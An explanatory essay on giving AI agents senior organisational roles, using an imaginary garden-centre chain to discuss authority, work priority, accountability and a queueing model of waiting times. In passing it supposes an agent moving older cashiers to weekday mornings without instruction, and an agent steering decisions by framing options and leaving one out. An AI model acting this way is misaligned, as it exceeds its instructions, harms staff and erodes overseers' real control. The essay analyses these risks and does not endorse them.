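# AI systems in senior organisational roles, and the risks of putting their work before human work

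## What it means to give an AI a senior role

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, spending money or assigning work. Most agents work under somebody, drafting a letter or fixing code for the person who asked. Some organisations now give an agent a job title, list it on the organisation chart beside the human staff, and let it direct people or commit company money. A senior role is one whose holder directs other people's work or makes decisions that bind the organisation. Putting an AI in such a role raises the questions of whether its work should come before the work of the people around it, and who is responsible when it gets something wrong.

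An imaginary chain of twelve garden centres makes an AI agent its operations manager. Every Thursday the agent writes the next week's rota for 140 staff. It approves purchases of up to £500 without asking anyone. For larger purchases, it checks the request against the budget and sends a one-page memo with a recommendation to the regional director, who clicks "approve" or "reject". The purchasing side of this example is based on a finance agent called Heath Ledger in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Heath Ledger has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, chases missing documents and schedules routine payments, but a human manager must sign before any money leaves the firm.

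The words "operations manager" run together four things that the chain could have handed out separately: a title, decision rights, work priority and accountability.

A senior title gives an AI system a place on the organisation chart but does not change its software. Wiles and colleagues point out that an "AI employee" is often the same technology as an agent that a person operates, and that the two differ in the decision rights the firm has formally granted.

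Decision rights are the decisions a role-holder may take without asking anyone. The garden-centre agent has them over the rota and over purchases up to £500. These rights attach to particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) distinguishes permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign and escalate, and an agent may hold any mixture of these, so there is no single answer to how senior it is. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, separates authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it carries them out. The garden-centre agent prepares its memo on a £20,000 greenhouse heater without help, but it doesn't have the authority to buy the heater.

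Work priority means putting one party's work before another's. The agent's title and £500 limit do not determine whether its requests are handled before a shop manager's.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. An AI agent can explain a decision, but it is harder for it to bear the consequences because it has no pay to lose and no career to damage. Wiles and colleagues expect an "accountability wedge", in which staff start to see the AI as responsible even though only people can be held accountable. Sometimes there is also a "responsibility gap", in which no person seems fairly to blame for a harm, perhaps because the director could not have seen the error and the software supplier could not have foreseen it.

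### Formal and real authority

The regional director's click exercises a right to decide, but the director may not effectively control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often little real authority. Top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

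Their model has a superior and a subordinate facing several possible projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Learning costs effort, and more of it the higher the probability. The superior's best project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. If she is informed, she picks her own best project. If she is not and he is, she approves whatever he proposes. Her expected payoff is therefore

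E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − (her cost of learning).

The middle term represents the rubber stamp. In the model, rubber-stamping is sensible, even though it sounds like a failing. A proposal from someone who has looked at the projects is worth αB on average, whereas she might pick one that loses money if she chose blind.

Suppose the regional director is in that position. She studies one memo in ten closely enough to form her own view, and the agent has a worked-out recommendation in 95 cases out of 100. The agent's proposal then determines the outcome of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the purchases that go to her, though she has formal authority over all of them. If she stops reading and approves everything, she keeps that formal authority, but all of the real authority is the agent's.

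In the model, the supervisor would also drift that way because the gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and closer to her own aims. With α and e both at 0.5, the factor (1 − αe) is 0.75. With both at 0.95, it is just under 0.1. A supervisor therefore has a good reason to stop checking a well-informed, well-aligned AI agent, which is a problem for anyone who hopes human sign-off will catch the rare serious mistake.

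Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and that the shorter the useful life of a decision, the more cursory the check. An AI agent can create both conditions, since it can write memos faster than anyone can read them and can write them minutes before a payment deadline. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as an open question how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without exhaustion and with few enough errors. Managers can also lose control before the memo arrives. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same economics to AI advice and concludes that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the sign-off. For example, a director buying a heater might compare three quotes without ever learning that there was a fourth.

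One part of the 1997 model applies poorly to AI. In that model, a subordinate investigates less when he expects his boss to overrule him, so a boss who gives up some control gets more initiative in return. There is no obvious reason to expect an AI agent to make less effort because the director rejected last week's memo. If it doesn't, a director who gives up control to it gets no extra initiative in return. Motivation still matters for human workers. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an employer choosing between an AI whose choices are closer to her own aims and a human who needs a reason to learn the job. When the employer wants the human's effort, she becomes more likely to leave the decision with the human, and will even spend less on making the AI reliable.

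An outsider trying to find out who holds real authority at the garden centres could count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. Aghion and Tirole suggest this measure, with a correction for subordinates who no longer propose what they know will fail. The count is not enough on its own, because a year without a rejection could mean either that the memos were excellent or that nobody read them. The outsider also needs to know whether the director could have said no for a reason. A check counts as human review only if the person doing it has the information, time and power to change the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets a similar standard, and warns that a reviewer who falls short of it may be blamed for outcomes she could not meaningfully control.

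### Three senses of work priority

Seniority among people usually brings some priority with it, and "putting the AI's work first" can mean at least three things.

*Order of service* concerns whose request gets handled first. For example, the agent and a shop manager might ask the IT desk for help at the same time, when the desk has only one technician.

*Claim on resources* concerns who gets budget, computing power, staff time and posts. In November the chain has £40,000 left, which it can spend either on more computing power for the agent or on replacing the plant buyer who retired in August.

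*Precedence in disagreement* concerns whose judgement or record stands when the AI and a person conflict. For example, the agent's log may show a cashier leaving at ten past four when the cashier remembers leaving at five, and payroll has to base the cashier's pay on one of those times.

An organisation can grant any of these without the others. A hospital laboratory may run the emergency department's samples first without giving that department the larger budget. The garden centres could answer the agent's tickets first because each takes ten seconds to close, and still believe the cashier over the agent's log. A reason for one kind of priority is therefore not a reason for another. The short time the agent's tickets take is a reason to answer them first, but not evidence that its log is right. Precedence in disagreement is closest to real authority, because when a record stands by default,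 the matter is settled before anyone with formal authority looks at it.

### Assistant, arbiter, manager

An AI's job title is a poor guide to its role in practice. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They asked who issued the decision that counted and who had to justify it or bear the consequences, and found three positions for the AI.

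| Position | Systems in the study | Who decides | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software that flags anomalies on scans or suggests diagnoses | The clinician | The clinician |
| Arbiter | Automated underwriting that approves or refuses loans | The system | The bank worker, who has to explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Scheduling, hiring and resource-allocation software | In effect the system, whose output is the default | Whoever departs from the output has to justify doing so |

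The arbiter row contains the clearest case of what Lee and colleagues call accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority has moved to the AI. Accountability is less clear in the manager row, where workers had to justify departing from the system but hardly ever had to justify following it. This leaves open who is accountable when everyone followed the system and it was wrong.

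Whether an AI system is an assistant or a manager depends on whether people are expected to follow its output, not on the technology. The researchers classed some systems that only made recommendations as managers because the organisation expected staff to follow them, whereas clinicians expected to evaluate and override theirs as a normal part of the job. The same program could be an assistant in one firm and a manager in another, or move from one role to the other as habits changed.

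The agent at the garden centres holds all three positions at once. It is a manager to the staff on its rota, and an arbiter to the clerk who must tell a shop why the agent turned down a £300 request. It is officially an assistant to the regional director, but it remains one only while the director needs no more justification to reject a memo than to approve it.

Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these positions exist, but not how common each one is. As the researchers acknowledge, the assistants were all in healthcare, the arbiters all in finance and the managers all in management, so some of what looks like an effect of the position may be an effect of the industry.

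### From dispatch software to agents

Machines were giving people instructions at work well before anyone thought of putting a machine on an organisation chart. Software has directed some factory labour since the 1970s, and dispatch programs, which match jobs to free workers, extended the practice beyond factories. By 2015, algorithms were allocating or evaluating the work of warehouse staff, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery drivers.

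Lee, Kusbit and colleagues named the practice "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines* (2015), a study of Uber and Lyft based on interviews with 21 drivers and 12 passengers. (Min Kyung Lee is also an author of the 2026 interview study.) The term now covers any use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. The researchers described three features of the apps that did the work of a human manager. The matching algorithm assigned trips, and Uber drivers had 15 seconds to accept one. A live map of surge prices gave drivers information that steered them towards busy areas. Passenger ratings and a record of accepted trips were used to evaluate drivers, who could lose access to the platform if they scored badly. These features let a few human managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

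The agents of 2025 and 2026 often have a title but little authority, unlike the ride-hailing algorithms, which had extensive decision rights and no title. Heath Ledger, for example, has a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart, but cannot pay bills. The new agents also differ from older systems in that they act across a whole workflow, drafting, following up, routing and scheduling, rather than doing one narrow task many times. Companies talk about them differently too. The bank BNY Mellon reports having "digital employees" on its payments team, and 23% of the managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed said that their organisation lists AI agents on its charts. In a few trials, including Andon Market, an AI agent has run a business.

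### What each kind of evidence can show

Very few claims about AI in senior roles rest on long experience, because the practice is too new. Several kinds of evidence are available, and they are useful for different purposes.

An argument shows what follows from its premises, so critics can see which premise to challenge, but it cannot show that the premises hold in any actual company. A mathematical model has the same use and the same limit, but is more rigorous. Aghion and Tirole prove that an overloaded superior loses real authority if people behave as their model assumes, and they acknowledge that real authority is hard to measure. Law determines who may hold an office and who is liable, but only within one jurisdiction and until the law changes. It is a much weaker guide to who was actually in control.

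Experiments are the best way to find causes. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play repeated rounds of a game that rewards betrayal in the short run and cooperation in the long run. Each player faced a human or a bot, and the researchers told some players the truth about which it was and lied to the rest. The bots were better than humans at drawing out cooperation, but lost this advantage when players knew they were bots. Finding this out required varying the label and the behaviour separately, and the same is true of studying an AI with a job title. Experiments are artificial, however, since a participant who approves a flawed budget in one does not have to live with it afterwards.

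A live trial shows how one AI system performed in one place, under real conditions and with real money, including failures that nobody had thought to test for. It usually lacks a comparison, though, so it cannot show what a human manager would have done in the same shop. The system may also be out of date by the time the results appear.

Surveys and workplace observation show how widespread a practice is and how people see it. They are poor evidence of cause, because firms choose whether to adopt AI agents and what to call them. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, the organisations with agents on their charts were more likely to be large and to be in technology or finance, so any difference between their staff and staff elsewhere could be due to size or industry.

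A case report can trace a single decision from the AI system that made it to the person it harmed, in more detail than any survey can. But people mostly write up cases in which something went wrong, so even a large collection of case reports can't show how often delegated decisions fail.

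## The argument that a senior AI's work should come first

Someone who thinks that a senior AI agent's work should come first could argue for it in four steps:

1. The organisation gave the AI agent a senior role because it expects the agent to decide better than anyone else it could appoint.
2. Senior roles have first call on shared time and money, because delay at the top delays everyone below.
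3. Whoever holds a role should have what the role needs.
4. So the AI agent's work comes first.

This argument is a reconstruction. The nearest published arguments are about whether an AI could replace a chief executive, and they mostly stop at step 1. The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *A Case for AI*, describes the chief executive's job as a set of tasks that software could learn, such as allocating capital, setting market strategy and picking people for top posts. He says the average chief executive of a major company costs as much as almost 400 workers. His piece is a polemic in support of striking screenwriters, and some of it is a joke. Nolan suggests, for example, that running a company can't be hard for an AI that can win at chess. He accepts step 1 with enthusiasm but rejects step 4. He doesn't want the machine's work to come first, and imagines employee-owned co-operatives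 managed by a "benevolent computer", with the interests of workers and the public programmed in.

Some executives take a similar view of their own jobs. *If AI can do your job, maybe it can also replace your CEO*, a 2024 New York Times story republished in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reports a survey by the online learning platform edX in which 47% of executives said that "most" or "all" of the chief executive's role should be automated or replaced by AI. EdX invited the respondents and paid them a small incentive, so they may not resemble executives in general. The story's other arguments are that software analyses markets more efficiently, doesn't get angry and costs less. These are reasons to let an AI do the work, but they don't establish whether its requests should go ahead of anyone else's.

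Steps 2 and 3 come from ordinary practice in firms. In *Authority and Agreement*, the philosopher David Owens (2026) borrows the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms have managers. If everyone at work were an independent contractor, they would have to renegotiate whenever a machine broke down or a colleague called in sick. It is cheaper to have a manager who can tell people where to go. But when the manager's instructions are late, everyone who depends on them is left idle or guessing, so it seems sensible to fix the manager's laptop before the intern's.

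### Three conclusions of different strength

Step 4 could mean any of the three kinds of priority, and each would take more from other people than the one before. At the garden centres, order of service would make a shop manager wait at the IT desk. A claim on resources would put the last £40,000 of the year into computing power, and the shops would go without a plant buyer. Precedence in disagreement would mean accepting the agent's log over the cashier's memory, and the cashier would lose fifty minutes' pay and any say in what happened.

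The premises don't support these three conclusions equally. Order of service depends on step 2 and hardly at all on step 1, since a late rota holds up 140 people whether the manager is mediocre or brilliant. Precedence in disagreement depends entirely on step 1, the quality of the agent's judgement. Step 2 doesn't support it, because the urgency of a decision is no evidence that it is right. A claim on resources needs step 3 and some reason to think that the money would do more good with the agent than elsewhere.

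### Does deciding best make anyone the boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the inference from knowing best to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor usually knows more medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Even if some people do know best what a government should do, others may reasonably doubt that these are the people who know. Estlund thinks a justification for ruling has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones. So even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

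Similarly, a cashier who doubts the log might be wrong, but she isn't being unreasonable. On Estlund's view, the fact that the system is usually right would not be enough to justify overruling her.

Estlund had tried out the argument in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, he asked for the missing principle linking expertise to authority. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best", if true, is at least a better credential than "because there are more of us". Caplan has a point against majority rule, but a firm doesn't usually choose between its most competent member and a vote of the staff. The employment contract gives it a third source of authority.

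This gives a defender of the argument a good reply to Estlund. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that bosses can be legitimate and objects only to "because I know best" as the reason. The staff of a garden centre signed contracts, whereas most people never agreed to their government. Owens argues that an employee makes a special kind of promise to act on the employer's behalf and follow instructions within the scope of the job. That promise could supply the principle that Estlund finds missing.

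It also makes competence matter less than step 1 suggests. Owens holds that a foolish order can still bind an employee, because a firm could not function if everyone followed their own judgement of what was best for it. If he is right, the AI agent's rota binds the staff because the chain has the authority to set their hours and has passed it on. A less able human in the same post would have the same authority. Owens also notes that a contract specifies whose direction employees must accept, although most contracts let the employer vary the terms. Someone who signed up to work for a person may feel that replacing that person with software goes beyond such a variation.

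The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a better defence of step 1 than the contract does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his theory, in which authority is a service to the people under it. One party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first party's directives as binding than by working things out for herself. Raz adds that directives should be based on those same reasons and that, once given, the directives replace them rather than being weighed alongside them.

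Suppose a shop manager wants enough staff on Saturday and fair hours for everyone. She knows her own shop, but the agent has sales and absence records for all twelve shops and can move spare workers between them. If following the agent's rota serves her aims better than writing her own, the agent passes Raz's test on the rota. Raz regards the ability to secure coordination as a major source of legitimacy, perhaps the main one, and writing a rota is mostly coordination.

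However, the theory gives the agent authority only over people who would do better by obeying it, and only on the matters where they would. The agent might write a better rota than a new shop manager, but a worse one than a manager who has run the same shop for twenty years. A senior title covers tasks both within and beyond an AI system's capabilities. Yasseri and colleagues review evidence that workers with AI help outperform unaided workers on the first kind of task and do worse on the second.

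High overall accuracy is also a weaker guide to who is right in a dispute than one might expect. Suppose the log is correct for 98 shifts in 100, cashiers remember correctly for 95 in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then the log is right and the cashier wrong in 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%, of shifts, and the cashier is right and the log wrong in 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%. Among disputes in which one of them is right, the log is wrong 28% of the time (1.9 out of 6.8). If payroll had to back the same side every time, it should back the log. But it could also check the till record, and it should, because the log is wrong in so many of these disputes.

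Several other difficulties arise when a firm tries to use Raz's theory for an AI agent:

- Cyr (2019), in *AI & Legitimate Authority*, applies the theory to algorithmic decision tools and identifies lack of transparency as a problem for the idea that a directive replaces the underlying reasons. If a shop manager knows that a coach party is coming on Saturday, she has to know whether the agent has already counted it. If she can't tell, she doesn't know whether to follow the rota or correct it.
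- Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, examines Raz's condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Staff who never see the agent's error rate are badly placed to do this.
- The compensatory view in *Authority and Expertise* is that an expert's authority makes up for the subject's own unreliability, and holds only if obeying doesn't land the subject with very similar problems. A director who defers to the agent because she is a poor judge of suppliers still has to judge when the agent has the wrong supplier.
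- Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, argues that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political decisions. The same may be true of the most senior decisions in business. The agent writes 52 rotas a year and can learn from each, but the chain will only once decide whether to open a thirteenth garden centre.

A defender could meet the first two by publishing the agent's inputs and its error rates for each kind of decision. This would be an improvement on most human managers, whose error rates nobody publishes. It would help less with the decision about the thirteenth garden centre, where there is no record to publish.

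The defender has some evidence about what happens when people keep the last word. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combinations of humans and AI did better on average than humans alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, with losses on decision-making tasks. So where the agent is the better decider, letting shop managers correct its rotas may well make them worse, and a firm that insists on it needs a reason other than accuracy. Adding the agent's advice may also do harm where the person is the better decider.

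Even someone who makes better decisions might have no right to insist that others follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which a client would do better by following a financial adviser's instructions. A client who ignores them is unwise, but doesn't have to answer to the adviser for it. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives without the authority having any right to obedience. This answers the objection to his theory but does little to support step 4, because "the AI's work comes first" is a claim about what the AI's role entitles it to.

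### Does priority belong to the task or its holder?

Step 2 gives delay as the reason for priority, and the delay comes from particular tasks. If the Thursday rota is late, 140 people don't know when they are working next week. If the agent's redesign of its own sales dashboard is late, nobody else has to wait. Meanwhile a weekend assistant with no seniority at all may be standing in a glasshouse where the heating has failed on a frosty night. A rule that served the most costly delay first would send the technician to the glasshouse, then to the rota, and to the dashboard when things were quiet. (A queueing model can put numbers on this.)

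Rank is a rough substitute for that rule. It saves the IT desk from asking how urgent everything is, and it works tolerably well for human managers because their time is scarce. If a manager's laptop is broken for an hour, the firm may lose an hour of its most expensive employee's work. An AI agent waiting for a technician can often get on with something else, so the delay harms almost only the people who depend on its work. The agent can also raise requests much faster than a person can. If they all go to the front of the queue, the IT desk may never get to the shop managers' requests.

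Some of a human manager's privileges exist to reward long service or to help keep her from leaving for a competitor. These reasons are unrelated to delay, and they do not apply to software.

Owens's account of employment also favours the task. He argues that an employer's authority exists for running the firm, and that managers who give orders must consider only how the firm functions. *The Role of Authority* reaches a compatible conclusion for a different reason. It argues that being able to play a role is not enough for authority, and that the practice the role belongs to must be justified. If serving senior staff first is justified because it prevents delay, it is not justified for requests that can wait without delaying anyone.

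Step 3, that whoever holds a role should have what the role needs, is hard to deny, but it applies equally to the shop manager, the cashier and the vacant post of plant buyer, so by itself it can't put anyone ahead of anyone else. It is also unclear where the agent's needs end, since more computing power might always make its forecasts slightly better. The £40,000 should go where it would do the most good. If the extra computing power would save £30,000 of unsold stock and a good plant buyer would save £55,000, the money should go on the buyer, even though the agent is more senior. Somebody other than the agent needs to make that comparison, because the agent drafts the garden centres' purchasing memos and would be making a recommendation about its own budget.

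A defender can fairly say that ranking every request and every item of spending also takes time, and that a simple default often saves enough time to justify a few mistakes. This is right where most of the agent's requests would delay other people if left waiting. It supports a default that staff can override, for example when the glasshouse heating fails.

### Does priority require someone to hold to account?

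If the shops run out of compost in April, a human operations manager has to explain why and may lose her job. Other people give her work priority, and in exchange she answers for the results. An AI agent can't answer for results in this way, and Owens's analysis of orders helps to explain how much this matters.

Owens conjectures that nobody can put another person under an obligation just by giving an order unless they also take responsibility for what that person does in obeying. He distinguishes three senses of "responsibility". An act is imputable to someone if it is up to them to justify it. They are culpable if it is imputable to them and they can't justify it. They are liable if they must bear the consequences, for instance by paying compensation. Suppose an employer orders a manager to dismiss a colleague who may not deserve it. The manager is still responsible for breaking the news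 tactfully, but the employer has to justify the dismissal itself. If the employer had only asked, the two would share that responsibility.

Owens writes about human employers, but his account creates a dilemma for an AI in a senior role. Suppose a retail chain's AI agent tells a shop manager to cut a cashier's hours. If this is an order, somebody has to take over responsibility for it, and the agent can't. Either the chain accepts responsibility for every instruction the agent gives, or those instructions are only requests and the shop manager remains partly responsible for following them. On Owens's account, a firm can't consistently require staff to obey the agent and also hold them responsible for the results.

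Other philosophers make similar demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Adams thinks an authority has standing to issue directives only if it is sufficiently trustworthy and recognises the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. The political philosopher Seth Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions adequately to the people they act for or whose permission they act with. An AI agent could perhaps meet Lazar's condition with good records, but it would need more than records to meet Adams's.

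#### The responsibility gap and its critics

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame, and that society must either give up such machines or live with a gap in responsibility.

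At the garden centres, the agent might find from sales data that weekend takings rise when younger staff are on the tills, and move the older cashiers to weekday mornings without being told to. The software supplier would never have heard of these shops, and the regional director would see only that the rota was full.

Critics deny that this leaves a gap in responsibility. Some argue that those in the chain knew they were installing a system whose decisions they couldn't fully predict, and can answer for that choice, much as a dog's owner answers for a bite she didn't foresee. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technology. Yasseri and colleagues leave responsibility with the people and organisations that establish, operate and oversee the system.

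These replies work well for accountability. Before anything goes wrong, the chain can name a person who will explain the agent's decisions, and it can promise to compensate anyone those decisions harm. The replies work less well for blame, because the regional director isn't at fault for the June rota just because the chain named her in January. Legal liability has its own rules.

On Owens's account, a human employee who acts without instructions, or against them, keeps a share of the responsibility, even if the employer is also at fault for poor supervision. When an AI agent acts outside its instructions, its supervisor may have been careless, but no employee holds the other share. The critics are right that somebody can nearly always answer for the decision to use the agent, but Matthias seems right that some of the blame that would have fallen on a human manager now falls on no one.

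#### The moral crumple zone

In practice, someone may still be blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

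The same facts can produce both a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame, and a moral crumple zone, in which the wrong person is blamed. When no one is clearly at fault, people look for whoever was closest, such as the regional director whose name is on the approval. The bank workers who had to explain an automated system's loan refusals were in a similar position.

Putting the AI's work first can make this worse. If the payments in the agent's memos are due in an hour and the memos take precedence over the director's other work, she has less time to check each one properly. If the agent's judgement also stands unless she can justify departing from it, she has lost most of her control over decisions she still signs. So the strongest of the three conclusions, that the AI's view should take precedence in a disagreement, is the hardest to combine with fair accountability.

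A defender's best reply is that the agent should have a human owner with enough power over it to be fairly held responsible for it. The owner would choose the agent's tasks, have time to inspect its decisions and be able to switch it off. The agent's requests could then go first because they are the owner's requests, just as a chief executive's assistant gets quick answers when phoning on her behalf. This is a good defence of the weaker conclusions, but it doesn't show that the agent should prevail in a disagreement, because the owner's judgement should settle any conflict between the agent and a cashier.

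### What the people around it might lose

If the agent writes the rota every week for five years, assistant managers no longer learn the business by writing rotas. In any given week it makes sense to let the agent do it, because its rota is better than a beginner's. The loss appears only when the regional director retires and nobody else has ever had to balance twelve shops against a budget. The agent's claim on resources can speed up this loss, because if the £40,000 goes on computing power, there is no plant buyer for a trainee to learn from.

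A defender can answer that training is a cost like any other, and that some skills are not worth preserving. The chain could have a trainee write the rota for one shop each month, or have trainees look for faults in the agent's rotas. But letting a trainee write the rota requires an exception to the agent's priority. The trainee's rota will usually be worse, so a rule that always favoured the best decider would rule out the exercise every month.

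The chain also needs people who can take over if the agent fails or the owner stops trusting it. Switching the agent off is not enough to bring back the way people worked before. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate over repeated rounds. Drivers made fewer reciprocal concessions when the vehicles had steering assistance, and the effect persisted after the researchers turned the assistance off. The experiment measured give-and-take between drivers, not skill, so it is only suggestive about firms. Still, shop managers who used to ring each other to trade staff on a bad Saturday might be slow to start again after years of leaving it to the agent. A monthly day without the agent would help, as would a second AI system in reserve, though the reserve would help less if the chain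 switched off the first system because of a fault that both might share.

The workers' standing also matters. Owens thinks it remains somewhat shameful for an adult to be ordered about, because her own view of what she ought to do doesn't determine what she does. He says people resent this even over a haircut. Good managers know this and give orders only as a last resort. In Owens's example, a manager who could instruct him to work with a difficult colleague instead explains that Owens is the only person who can manage it, and he agrees. An AI agent could give the same explanation, but it would be only a courtesy if the firm had already decided that the agent's judgement would stand.

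An AI manager could also improve people's standing. Phoebe Moore, a management professor quoted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, suggests that experienced and self-motivated workers may not need a human boss, and that software for managing themselves could give them more control. Owens observes that many people will accept a contract full of detailed obligations and still hate taking orders, because they agreed to the obligations beforehand. A rota that follows published rules, with swaps that staff can arrange among themselves, might therefore feel less like taking orders. This is a reason to use an AI agent for scheduling, but not to rank its requests above the cashier's or its log above her word.

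### Which steps survive

Step 1 holds for particular decisions on which the agent has a record of doing better, and people have reason to follow the agent on those. It doesn't hold for a whole senior role. The agent's authority to give instructions comes from the firm. Step 3 is true of everyone in the organisation, so it doesn't give anyone's work priority.

Step 2 is the strongest step if "roles" is changed to "tasks". Tasks that many people are waiting on should go first, whoever is doing them. This often supports giving a senior AI agent priority in order of service, because people are waiting on much of its work. It supports giving the agent priority for resources only when the money would do more good there than anywhere else. For precedence in disagreement, the argument can justify at most a presumption in favour of records that have proved accurate, and a human reviewer must be free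 to set that presumption aside.

At the garden centres, then, the technician fixes the agent's rota software on Thursday before dealing with a shop manager's printer, and leaves the agent's dashboard until Friday. The £40,000 goes to whichever use would save more. Payroll checks the till record before it docks the cashier's pay for the fifty minutes.

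## What a queueing model shows about priority

When an AI agent's requests go to the front of a queue, the people behind them wait longer. A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how much longer.

Suppose the garden centres' regional director spends her day reviewing requests for approval, some from staff and some from the AI agent. Requests arrive at random, and her review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. She finishes each review before starting the next, however urgent the next one is.

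The model needs three quantities. The service rate, μ, is the number of reviews she can complete in an hour. Utilisation, ρ, is the number of requests arriving per hour divided by μ, which is also the share of her time that reviews take up. W0 is the average time that a new request waits for the review already in progress, and equals ρ/μ. The new request finds her busy with probability ρ, and if she is busy, she needs another 1/μ hours on average to finish. (With exponential times, the time a review has already taken is no guide to how much longer it will take.)

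If she takes requests in order of arrival, a new request waits for the review in progress and then for everything ahead of it in the queue. The average number in the queue is the arrival rate times the average wait, W, so clearing it takes ρW hours. Therefore W = W0 + ρW, which gives

W = W0/(1 − ρ).

Now suppose that one class of request always goes first, and let ρ1 be the arrival rate of that class divided by μ. A favoured request has only other favoured requests ahead of it, so its average wait is

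W0/(1 − ρ1).

A request from the other class waits for everything already in the queue, and also for any favoured requests that arrive while it is waiting. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, adds up these parts and gets

W0/((1 − ρ1)(1 − ρ)).

Formulas of this kind go back to *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (Cobham, 1954), which used the example of urgent and routine messages on a crowded communication channel.

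### How long each side waits

Suppose the director completes 10 reviews an hour and receives 2 requests an hour from staff and 6 from the AI agent. Then ρ is 0.8 and W0 is 0.08 hours, or 4.8 minutes. Without priority, requests wait 4.8/0.2 = 24 minutes on average. If the AI agent goes first, its requests wait an average of 4.8/0.4 = 12 minutes and staff requests wait 4.8/(0.4 × 0.2) = 60 minutes. If staff go first, their requests wait an average of 6 minutes and the AI agent's wait 30 minutes.

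The gap widens quickly as the director gets busier. The right half of the table shows the waits when the AI sends 7.5 requests an hour.

| Who goes first | Staff wait (6 AI requests an hour) | AI waits (6 an hour) | Staff wait (7.5 an hour) | AI waits (7.5 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| The AI | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 7.6 hours | 23 minutes |
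| People | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.4 hours |

A 25% increase in the AI's requests raises staff waiting time from an hour to most of a working day if the AI has priority, but adds about a minute if staff have priority.

Above 8 AI requests an hour, more work arrives than the director can do. Cobham first thought his formula still held under permanent overload, but withdrew the claim in *Priority Assignment—A Correction* (1955). If the AI sends 9 requests an hour and they go first, the director has time for only one of the two staff requests that arrive each hour, so the staff queue grows by about eight requests in an eight-hour day. If staff requests go first, they wait about seven and a half minutes, and the AI's queue grows instead.

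Priority doesn't create extra reviewing time. In the first example, the average wait across all eight requests is 24 minutes whoever goes first. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved a more general result. For a wide range of service orders, the average waits of the different classes of request, each weighted by that class's load, add up to the same total. Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, gives a very short proof for a single server. If two neighbours in the queue swap places, the one moving forward waits less by the other's service time, and the one moving back waits more by the first one's service time. If the service times are equal, these changes cancel out.

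This is why putting the AI first delays staff so much. Each of the six AI requests waits 12 minutes less, so the two staff requests wait 72 minutes more in total, an average of 36 minutes each. Giving priority to the smaller group, whether staff or AI, adds much less delay to each request in the other group.

### Whose delay costs more

The waits alone don't determine who should go first, because an hour's delay may matter more for some requests than for others. Swapping neighbours also gives a rule for this. Let an hour's delay to request A cost cA, and let A take 1/μA hours to review, with cB and μB defined in the same way for request B. If A goes first, B's extra wait costs cB/μA. If B goes first, A's extra wait costs cA/μB. Serving A first is cheaper when cB/μA is less than cA/μB, which is the same as

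cA·μA > cB·μB.

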